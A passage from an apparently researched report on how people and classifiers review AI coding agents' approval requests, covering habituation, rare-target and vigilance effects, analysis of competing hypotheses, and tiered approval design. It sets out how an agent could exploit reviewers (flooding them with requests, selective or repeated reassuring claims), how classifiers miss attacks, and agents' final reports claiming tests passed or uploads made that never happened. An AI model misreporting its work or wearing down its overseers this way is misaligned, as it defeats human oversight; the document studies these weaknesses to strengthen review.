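The benefit was narrow, though. When students had to look for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained that letter. Eye tracking showed that the extra targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more items. A company that plants only database deletions may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing database deletions but not other harmful actions. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing shell commands, but the result is a reason to vary what a company plants.

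Other attempts to add targets have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, and only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting extra targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that left the effect in place, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback about which parts of the display a person had not looked at.

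A company would have to plant many dangerous actions to make danger seem more common to reviewers. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, it would need to plant about nine per 1,000 real requests to make 1% of all requests dangerous, and about 110 to reach the 10% that counted as rare in Becker's experiment. A few planted actions a month can be enough to measure the catch rate, but they are unlikely to improve it by making danger seem more common.

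### Keeping watch

Psychologists have studied the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch, since the Second World War. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) that radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They also did worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes.

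Later laboratory studies found the largest declines when events come quickly and when people must compare each one with something they remember. Current theories attribute the declines either to overload, where continuous watching demands more attention than people can keep supplying, or to underload, where a monotonous task gives them too little to do and their minds drift. The findings on mind wandering fit underload better.

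The signal in Mackworth's task lasted only a moment, so anyone who looked away missed it. Medical images, by contrast, stay on the screen until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Most approval prompts do too, so a reviewer whose mind has drifted can still reread the command before she answers.

Field studies support a decline much less strongly than laboratory studies do. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier field studies. One, the wartime radar report, contains little detail about its methods. A later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Airport screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes, with breaks when they chose, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20. In Norwegian breast screening, radiologists found about 5% fewer cancers per woman screened by the hundredth case than in the first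 ten, while their false alarms fell by 19%.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. They counted how many cases an expert had read since her last break of at least 20 minutes. Over the first 200 cases after a break, which take most experts more than two hours, the share of cancers detected didn't change reliably. But the time spent on each case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. For part of the data, two experts had read the same cases in opposite orders, and both showed these trends, so the mix of cases can't explain them.

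The finding on cancers is consistent with a moderate decline in detection. Every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower end of that interval, the odds would fall by about a fifth over 200 cases.

The experts also became less willing to raise an alarm as a session continued, without any clear loss of sensitivity. In breast screening, this spared women unnecessary tests. A reviewer of AI agents who changed similarly would approve faster and refuse less often. Whether she approved more dangerous actions would depend on which refusals she stopped making. The experts chose their own pace and breaks, while an agent may send its next request at any time.

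### An experiment that could tell the causes apart

In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who met the dangerous command late had seen more prompts, had worked for longer and had gone longer without meeting danger. All three causes therefore predict the same fall. An experiment can separate them by varying each condition on its own:

- the reviewer answers either 20 or 100 prompts before the final test;
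- she spends either 30 or 90 minutes on them, watching the agent's log between prompts;
- either 5% or 25% of those prompts are dangerous.

The researchers would randomly assign reviewers to the eight combinations of these options. Every reviewer would finish with the same planted action, worded identically. If habituation matters, reviewers who have answered 100 prompts should catch it less often than those who have answered 20, given the same session length and share of dangerous prompts. The prevalence effect predicts a lower catch rate when 5% of the earlier prompts were dangerous than when 25% were, and the vigilance decrement predicts a lower rate after 90 minutes than after 30. The researchers would also need the false alarm rates on harmless prompts to tell whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

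Because every reviewer contributes to all three comparisons, the experiment doesn't need three times as many people. If one cause produced the whole fall in Anthropic's experiment, about 206 reviewers would probably be enough to detect it, the same number needed for a simple comparison of early and late prompts. Detecting a cause that lowered the catch rate only from 17% to 12% would require about 1,550 reviewers. Testing whether the causes strengthen one another would require even more.

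Reviewers who answer 100 prompts in 30 minutes have 18 seconds for each, so they may miss more just because they are hurried. The researchers could check this by comparing 20 and 100 prompts only among the 90-minute groups, where reviewers have at least 54 seconds per prompt. They could also change the look of the final prompt for half of the reviewers, which should reduce misses most if habituation is the cause.

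### When asking about everything is less safe

If catch rates fall as prompts accumulate, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less useful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this idea into a simple model. The reviewer catches every dangerous request until she reaches her capacity, *C*. After that, her reliability falls by 0.02 with each request until it reaches a floor of 0.2. At request number *ℓ*, her reliability is

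*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, her reliability at request 50 is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. She reaches the floor at request 65 and from then on catches one dangerous request in five.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the dangerous ones are equally likely to come at any point. An automatic filter can select which actions the reviewer sees, and the rest go ahead without review. The share of actions that each filter shows the reviewer is invented for this example.

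| Actions shown to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions among them | Her average reliability | Dangerous actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| The 40 most suspicious | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| The 25 most suspicious | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| 40 chosen at random | 40% | 94% | 38% |

In this model, a reviewer catches more dangerous actions when she sees only the 40 most suspicious actions than when she sees everything, even though a fifth of the dangerous ones never reach her. This works only if the filter is good. If it chooses at random, she always catches less when she sees fewer actions, because even an exhausted reviewer catches some of the dangerous actions she sees.

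Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, using risk scores from a language model as the filter. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of them through. So many dangerous actions got through partly because Turan chose difficult cases on which the filter did badly.

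This is a simulation, and nobody has fitted its curve to real reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the assumed decline in reliability. If reliability fell by 0.002 per request instead of 0.02, a reviewer who saw all 100 actions in the example would catch 94% of the dangerous ones, compared with 80% if she saw only the 40 most suspicious. It would then be better to ask about every action. The simulation also assumes that a fresh reviewer misses nothing, which is far from what Anthropic measured.

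The model doesn't account for rest, elapsed time or how rarely requests are dangerous. Including that rarity could strengthen Turan's conclusion, because a filter that removes mostly harmless requests makes dangerous ones a larger share of those that remain. Someone who wants a harmful action approved could also overload a reviewer with requests so that the reviewer is more likely to miss it.

### Which of the three an author could exploit

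An agent can trigger habituation by sending many similar requests. Approval becomes automatic because it is nearly always the right answer. It is less clear how well people with training resist this. The students in the app store study had their own phones and course credit at stake, but they were not professionals. Akhawe and Felt found that users of early test versions of browsers, who were probably more technical than most, clicked through several kinds of warning more often than other users. Habituation is probably exploitable, but the grade for the evidence is "measured only in other settings".

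An author has to do almost nothing to exploit the prevalence effect, because dangerous requests are already rare, though choosing an unusual kind of harm could strengthen it. The effect favours approval, since approving a request is equivalent to reporting that no target is present. It also persists in radiologists and airport screeners. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that motivation weakens the effect, so having something at stake may weaken it too. But in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), rarity had a stronger influence than rewards when the two conflicted. The grade is again "measured only in other settings", but the evidence on experts is better than it is for habituation, and the prevalence effect should count as exploitable.

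An agent could cause a vigilance decrement by keeping its reviewer at work for longer, and a reviewer who stops noticing dangerous actions will approve them. It is unclear whether this happens to trained people doing real work at their own pace. Most field studies found no decline in detection, and the Norwegian study found a small decline that might have had other causes. The vigilance decrement is therefore graded "disputed" and should not count as exploitable on current evidence.

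## Structured analytic techniques: procedures and trials

Much like a reviewer reading a curated report, intelligence analysts judge incomplete evidence, some of it from people who want to mislead them. Their agencies have responded with structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step methods meant to limit bias. A company could use these for its approvals, but they take time, and researchers have properly tested only a few.

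### Where the techniques come from

In the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), an analyst scores each item of evidence against several explanations and keeps the one the evidence contradicts least. It comes from *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book by a CIA analyst who thought his colleagues paid too much attention to evidence for the answer they already preferred.

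Structured analytic techniques were at first optional for intelligence analysts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq exposed serious intelligence failures, a 2004 law made the techniques compulsory in American intelligence work, and Britain introduced similar reforms. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, sorts the techniques into three kinds. Some lay out assumptions and arguments so that others can check them, some challenge the current view, and some help people imagine other outcomes.

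The official American handbook says that ACH has proved highly effective when there is a large amount of data to absorb. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the handbook cites no evidence for this.

### ACH on one approval request

Suppose an agent asks to run "terraform destroy", as Grigorev's did, and reports that the command will remove some duplicate servers. The evidence in this example is invented. The eight steps come from Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* and the later version that Mandel and colleagues tested.

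1. Identify the possible explanations. The action may be as described, the agent may have made an honest mistake, or the report may misdescribe the action in a way that favours approval. Heuer wanted a group with different perspectives to do this, but a company can write down these three once and use them for every request.
2. List the important evidence for and against each explanation.
3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Rate how well each item fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
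4. Delete the rows that don't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The explanation with the fewest points against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the other explanations are.
8. Say what later observations would change it.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | As described | Honest mistake | Misdescribed |
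|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This removes only the duplicates" | Agent | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Terraform created the duplicates | Agent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Three tests passed | Agent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The list of what the command would remove includes a live database | Reviewer ran it | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| The agent never opened that list before writing its report | Log kept by the surrounding software | 0 | +1 | −1 |
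| **Points against** | | **−2** | **0** | **−1** |

The agent supplied the first three rows, and they fit all three explanations. An agent would say that its command removes only duplicates whether it was right, mistaken or hiding something. Step 4 therefore deletes all three rows. The two remaining rows come from outside the agent's report. They show that the command doesn't do what the agent says it does, and that an honest mistake is the most likely reason.

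In step 6, the reviewer would notice that her refusal depends entirely on the list. If the agent had pasted that list into its report, she would have to run the command herself to reproduce it. Her preference for "honest mistake" over "misdescribed" depends on a single −1, so she should treat it as tentative. She doesn't need to decide between the two to refuse the request, although the answer affects how far she trusts the agent afterwards.

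Bayes' rule gives the same result in numbers. For any piece of evidence *E*,

odds after = odds before × P(*E* | as described) / P(*E* | misdescribed).

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the report misdescribes the action and, for simplicity, ignores honest mistakes. An agent whose command does what it says will claim to remove only duplicates perhaps 99% of the time, and an agent that misdescribes its command will make the same claim perhaps 95% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 1.04, so reading the claim lowers her estimate from 10% to 9.6%. Now suppose she runs the list and it shows only duplicates. If that happens 95% of the time when the report is accurate and 5% when it isn't, the ratio is 19 and her estimate falls from 10% to 0.6%.

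### Missing evidence and deception

Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, says that the explanations analysts list will frequently include deception by another country or group. It also advises them not to drop a reasonable explanation just because they lack evidence for it. This is good advice for approvals, because a successful deception leaves little evidence in the report.

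*Analysis of Competing Hypothesis* (Fleisher and Bensoussan, 2007), a set of textbook slides based on Heuer's steps, adds that the list of evidence should include what is absent as well as what is present. A reviewer could ask what she would expect to see if the action were as described. For example, a request to delete servers should normally come with a list of them. If it doesn't, the omission gets its own row, with a −1 under "as described". To notice an omission, she first has to know what an accurate report would contain.

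However, ACH's scoring rule handles deception badly. It counts only contradictions, and almost nothing contradicts the idea that a clever author arranged the evidence. "Misdescribed" will therefore usually score close to zero and may tie with the true explanation, even when the request is harmless. Before the reviewer has looked at anything outside the report, all three explanations score exactly zero. Under the ACH instructions tested in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), a tie means the explanations are about equally probable. That would give every unchecked request a two-in-three chance of being wrong, when perhaps one in 1,000 actually is. ACH has no step that accounts for how common each explanation is, so the reviewer has to do that separately.

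The rule can also lead two people who agree about the evidence to opposite conclusions, if one uses the strongest rating more readily than the other. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, five items count mildly against explanation A, at −1 each, and three count more strongly against B. Someone who rates each of the three at −2 gets −5 for A and −6 for B, and so prefers A. Someone who uses −2 sparingly and rates them at −1 gets −5 and −3, and so prefers B. Mandel and colleagues mistakenly swap these two outcomes in their paper.

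### First impressions in a long case

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports the trial most like a real investigation. A journal published it in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, and it is usually cited under his name. Twenty-four employees of a research company, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, considered why a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa had exploded in 1989. The possible explanations were that a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that static electricity had set it off, or that the gun captain had planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch. Twelve participants first worked through an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read the evidence. The task took two hours or less.

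The researchers had arranged the evidence so that the first half favoured ramming and the gun captain. All the contradicting evidence came in the second half, and by the end static electricity had the least evidence against it. If ACH protected people from their first impressions, the ACH group should have moved to static electricity. Both groups still put ramming first. The ACH group gave ramming 36 points and static electricity 32, while the other group gave them 43 and 29. The small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The test was also weak, because participants didn't always agree with the researchers about what the evidence showed, so someone who stayed with ramming may have had good reasons.

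Cheikes and colleagues also checked for confirmation bias by measuring how closely a person's confidence in an explanation predicted how favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it. The correlation was not reliably different with ACH (0.28) and without it (0.36). Among people who had never worked as analysts, ACH seemed to reduce the bias a great deal (0.19 with ACH, 0.77 without), but the 0.77 comes from five people, and the calculation treats nine correlated measurements from each of them as independent. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no reliable difference (0.30 with, 0.18 without).

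Participants sometimes treated evidence as favouring or contradicting an explanation when the researchers thought it did neither. These misreadings were no rarer with ACH, but 52% of them favoured the explanation, compared with 78% without it. An agent's report is full of statements that fit every explanation, so a method that stops approvers from counting them as support would be useful.

### Fifty British analysts

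The main trial on working analysts tested 50 analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, during a training course at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, had a half-day of ACH training before the test and had to use the method in it. The others had the training afterwards. Mandel and colleagues analysed the answers, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, analysed the written working.

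The analysts had to say which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), how common 12 characteristics, such as wearing traditional clothing, were in each tribe, and which of these characteristics the man had. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities, with the Conda the most likely tribe at 46%.

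| | ACH | No technique |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between ratings of each clue's usefulness and its real value | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Conclusion matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the four probabilities (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |
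| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |

The analysts who used ACH were much better at telling which clues mattered, but their answers were no more accurate. Both groups did only slightly better than someone choosing a tribe at random. The differences in the last three rows are not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that ACH made anyone worse. It does count against a large benefit, because the 95% interval for the average error runs from two points better with ACH to 11 points worse.

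The tribes' population shares probably explain part of the disappointing results. A person who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the size of the tribes would have given the Acanda 36% and the Conda 33%. She would then have chosen the Acanda, the smallest tribe, whose real probability was 8%. A reviewer who forgets how rare dangerous requests are would make the same kind of mistake and refuse too many requests.

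Few analysts used ACH as designed. Only five of the 25 based their conclusion solely on contradicting evidence, as the method requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. The 19 arguably used a better method than the official one, because ignoring favourable evidence discards information. Only one of the 25 applied the rating scale consistently. Dhami and colleagues also mention army intelligence officers who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

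### Trials since then

The tribe problem gave people exact numbers that they could trust completely, which real analysts never have. Karvetski and Mandel therefore tested ACH on vaguer evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check, which made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and from two informants rated for reliability. There was no correct answer, so the researchers measured whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another.

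ACH did not improve consistency on any measure. The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair were identical except that the two labels were swapped, so each person should have given matching answers to both. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without, and the gap between those averages was on the edge of statistical significance.

Karvetski and Mandel also looked at claims from a kind of informant that some participants had said beforehand would be right only half the time. Such claims fit both answers equally well, so they should have counted for nothing. In the ACH matrix, they still counted in favour of whatever the informant had said, with about 32% of the weight of a claim certain to be true. Similarly, the agent's rows in the approval matrix could count for more than they should, even when the reviewer knows that the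 agent would have written them anyway.

The same paper summarises two other experiments. In Whitesmith (2019), ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. In Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), people's averaged probability judgements were less accurate after they used ACH than before. Users of ACH also tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate pieces of evidence. Someone writing a curated report could exploit this by stating one reassuring fact in five ways, which would fill five rows of the ACH matrix.

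None of these trials gave people an AI assistant or asked them to approve an action. They also come from a small group of researchers. Mandel wrote or co-wrote four of the six papers, two of which describe the same 50 analysts, and he argues for statistical methods as an alternative. But the separate trials by Whitesmith and by Cheikes and colleagues also found no general benefit.

### The case for the techniques

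A 2017 review by Coulthart examined 12 structured techniques and concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this conclusion because the studies available at the time had small samples, often lacked a proper control group and rarely measured accuracy. The review also appeared before most of the trials described here. Artner and colleagues cite two older experiments with American military analysts, in which a structured method markedly improved accuracy on one problem and had little effect on the other.

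Artner and colleagues also examined a small sample of American intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. Analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that had more possible outcomes, and a broader range doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate answer. But considering more possibilities is valuable when approving an agent's action. Grigorev approved his agent's command because it didn't occur to him that the state file might have changed. A blank column headed "honest mistake" might have made him think about it.

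A matrix also leaves a written record, so if an approval turns out badly, a supervisor can see which evidence the reviewer had and whether any of it came from outside the report. Artner and colleagues consider this openness one of the techniques' main advantages, although they found that the logic behind the techniques was not always clear in the publications they read. The record can also mislead anyone who later relies on it. In the British trial, nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices.

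Critics usually object that the trials use short, artificial tasks and give people very little training. Mandel and colleagues accept that the tribe problem was artificial, but see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. But a matrix helps people keep track of more evidence than they can remember, so it could fail to help with 12 clues on a single page and still help with a larger problem. The USS Iowa trial, with 60 items, was a fairer test of this advantage, but it was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

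The complaint that a half-day course may not be enough to learn ACH matters less for approvals, because few companies would give their reviewers more training. Companies need to know whether reviewers with that much training make better decisions, and the British trial measured nearly that.

Analysts themselves object to the time structured techniques take. Artner and colleagues heard this in almost all of their interviews, especially about reports with short deadlines. Advocates answer that structured work at the start saves time on editing and coordination later. Approving an agent's action involves no such later stage, so the reviewer would not recover the time.

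### Devil's advocacy and the premortem

In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to argue against the favoured decision, whatever they think of it. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies have found that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in the answer they already preferred. The group can feel that it has dealt with the objections.

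Sincere disagreement seems to work better than role-played disagreement. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the part. Sincere dissent led groups to produce more original ideas. The experiment didn't test whether groups made correct decisions, so it doesn't show that dissent would help reviewers catch more bad requests. A company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it can ask a second person to judge the request before hearing the first person's opinion, so that any disagreement is real.

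A language model told to argue against every request is an assigned advocate too. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, having a model argue for both answers did not reliably improve accuracy. An advocate that sees only the agent's report also has little evidence to argue from. It would be more useful if it could read the logs and list the affected resources itself.

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. A reviewer would imagine that it is the next morning and the command she approved has taken the site down, then explain how it happened. This resembles considering the opposite, except that she treats the failure as a fact instead of a possibility.

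Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 with 178 people, who assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing arguments for and against it. But lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, and participants may have just become more cautious without getting better at telling good plans from bad ones. Klein had also developed the technique. For people approving an agent's actions, a premortem is probably most useful for suggesting what to check.

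### What made analysts more accurate

Mandel and colleagues did reduce the British analysts' errors by adjusting their probabilities afterwards, which required no extra work from the analysts. The four probabilities should have added up to 100% but usually came to much more. The adjustment was a form of recalibration, which means correcting judgements statistically after people have made them. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%. The smallest correction that brings the total to 100% takes five points from each, leaving 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

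This reduced the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. Simply dividing each number by the total reduced it to 13 points. When the researchers then averaged the corrected judgements of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging three analysts' judgements produced much of that further gain.

Part of this improvement came from the arithmetic alone. Random numbers also became more accurate when the researchers corrected and averaged them, because both steps pull extreme values towards the middle. But averaging made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which it didn't do for random numbers. The analysts' judgements therefore contained some information that individual errors had hidden. The trial used only one problem, so the size of the gains may not carry over to others.

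Mandel and colleagues cite other evidence from real intelligence work. Analysts' forecasts tended to be too cautious, and making them more extreme by a fixed rule removed much of the error. American analysts also made forecasts in a classified prediction market, which pooled their forecasts and shared them with the participants. The market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those produced in the ordinary way.

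Averaging works when people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer's estimate of a risk is typically off by *s* points for reasons of her own, and the agent's report shifts everyone's estimate by *b* points in the same direction. The typical error of an average of *n* reviewers is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

The table uses an *s* of 20.

| Reviewers averaged | Typical error with no shared shift | Typical error if the report shifts everyone by 30 points |
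|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 12 | 32 |
| 50 | 3 | 30 |

Averaging the judgments of fifty people who have read the same curated report is hardly better than asking one of them. To gain from averaging, a company would have to give reviewers different evidence, or have them judge the action before they read the agent's account of it.

An approval is also a yes-or-no decision, so a company would more often combine votes than probabilities. The table uses the rates for volunteers who saw a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues to show what three such reviewers would achieve if their errors were independent.

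| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Refuse if at least two of three refuse | 43% | 2% | 1.9 |
| Refuse if any of three refuses | 83% | 23% | 1.7 |

With three reviewers, majority voting and letting any one reviewer block an action both separate dangerous requests from harmless ones better than a single reviewer does. But majority voting only reduces false alarms, and catches no more dangerous requests than one reviewer. A company worried about disasters should let any one reviewer block the action, but only where it can accept blocking nearly a quarter of harmless requests. Real reviewers would gain less, because they tend to miss the same things.

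### A verdict on each technique

The times in this table are rough estimates of how much each technique adds to an ordinary review of one request. The other columns are based on the trials and on reasoning about how each technique works, because nobody has tested these techniques on agent approvals.

| Technique | Against anchoring | Against selective presentation | In long sessions | Extra time |
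|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH | No benefit found for first impressions or order of evidence | Useful only if some rows come from outside the report | Probably harmful, since the matrix soon becomes a routine | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Doubtful; may increase confidence in the first answer | Useful if the advocate has separate access to the evidence | A fresh person may help | 5 to 15 minutes of a second person's time |
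| Premortem | Plausible but unproven | May suggest which missing fact to look for | Answers soon become repetitive | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Recalibration | Corrects a consistent shift if the company has measured it | None, unless past errors reveal a stable slant | Could correct a measured drift in the criterion, but not lost attention | Under a minute, to enter probabilities |
| Averaging three independent judgements | Good if reviewers judge before they see the agent's rating | None if they all read the same report | Mixed, since each reviewer has more requests to answer | Two more reviews |

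At 15 minutes each, ACH matrices for a hundred requests would take 25 hours, so no company could use the method for every request. For a command that could cause a 24-hour outage, a matrix saves time on average only if it has a better than one in 96 chance of preventing the outage. Listing what the command will remove takes about five minutes and provides the row that decided the example, so a reviewer who has time for only one should make the list.

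## Designing an approval procedure that resists these biases

Even a five-minute check is too slow for every request. If a team's agents send 400 requests a day, spending five minutes listing the effects of each one would take 33 hours. Whoever designs an approval procedure therefore has to decide first which actions a person should review, and then how.

### Which actions should reach a person

Whether to review an action carefully depends on how much harm it could do and how easily someone could undo it. Suppose a careful review takes six minutes. If a deletion would take 24 hours to repair, the review saves time on average when it has a better than one in 240 chance of preventing the loss. If the same deletion only moves files to a recycle bin, and restoring them takes five minutes, a six-minute review can never save time.

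Making an action reversible is often better than asking someone to approve it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and recycle bins whenever the task permits. Low-risk steps, such as moving between web pages, can go ahead if they are logged and checked later, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or explicit approval. The designer should decide separately how to handle payments, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders, which don't all need the same treatment.

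Some products already have such tiers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for simple confirmation or hand control back to the user, who can then change the details of an action before it runs.

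Irreversible commands seem to be rare enough for people to review properly. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 actions from real coding sessions, most of them with Claude Code. Only 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. But the patterns cover only a few kinds of harm and would miss a payment or an email to the wrong customer, so a company's own list of irreversible actions will catch more.

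When sorting requests, a company must not rely on how the agent describes its action, because a selective report could get a dangerous request handled as routine. It must also consider more than the type of command. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine when it goes to the team's private store but a leak when it goes to a public one. The company should also add up the effects of related steps, since an agent can split one large deletion into many small ones.

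### Letting software check first

An automated check can sort the requests that simple rules can't. In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described in March, actions that only read or search run immediately, as do edits inside the project folder, because developers can undo them. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that checks the action against a list of forbidden kinds of action, the exceptions to that list, and what the user has authorised.

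The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged and allows most of the harmless ones. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, decisions go back to the user.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
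| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes sense when nobody will review the flagged actions. A company with reviewers could use the cautious first stage alone as its filter. Reviewers would then see about 34 out of 400 harmless actions and about 93% of the overreaching ones. With both stages, they would see fewer than two of the 400 harmless actions but only 83% of the overreaching ones. The percentages for overreaching actions are rough because they come from just 52 cases.

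In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

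Deliberate attacks also get through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

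Clear written rules can make such checks more accurate. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested automated checks on 2,643 invented agent actions, using 28 rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules raised the catch rate for all 23 models compared, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them also gave fewer false alarms. One model went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while its false alarm rate fell from 30.6% to 4.8%, so it became better at telling violations from permitted actions. Each check took about an eighth of a second, and 400 would cost less than 20 cents. But Beno works for a vendor in this field, and invented actions may be easier to classify than real ones. Even with a 4.8% false alarm rate, the check would interrupt about 19 of 400 harmless requests.

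### Why people should still review high-stakes changes

Auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

People can compensate for the classifier's main weakness. The person who wrote "clean up the PR" knows whether she meant for the agent to overwrite the history, so the procedure can ask her directly. She may also do much better than the testers if she sees a few well-documented requests instead of a long series of prompts, though nobody has measured the difference. An attacker can also test attacks on a copy of a widely used classifier until one gets through, which is harder to do with a particular company's reviewers.

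The argument is weaker if the reviewer relies on the classifier's verdict or misses the same commands it does. Requests that reach her after repeated blocks deserve extra suspicion, so the approval screen should show what the classifier blocked and why.

Sending the reviewer only a few requests also limits habituation, and in Turan's simulation a good filter did better than asking about everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns of attacks designed to wear reviewers down with approval requests. A company can guard against these by limiting how many requests an agent can send each reviewer and pausing the agent when it reaches the limit.

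### The action and the agent's account of it

An agent's final report is a poor record of its work. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed, it mentioned only about one action in 11. A short report has to leave out a lot, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. Unsupported claims are a bigger problem. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actions taken.

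These examples are reports on finished work, not approval requests, but an approval request often relies on claims about earlier steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't determine how often the claims were false, because the language model they used to judge the claims agreed poorly with a human reader. The examples show only that a claim such as "tests passed" needs a link to the test run.

Even an automated reviewer does worse when it reads the agent's account. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and tool outputs from a session before a classifier reviews it, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier was worse at judging overreaching actions.

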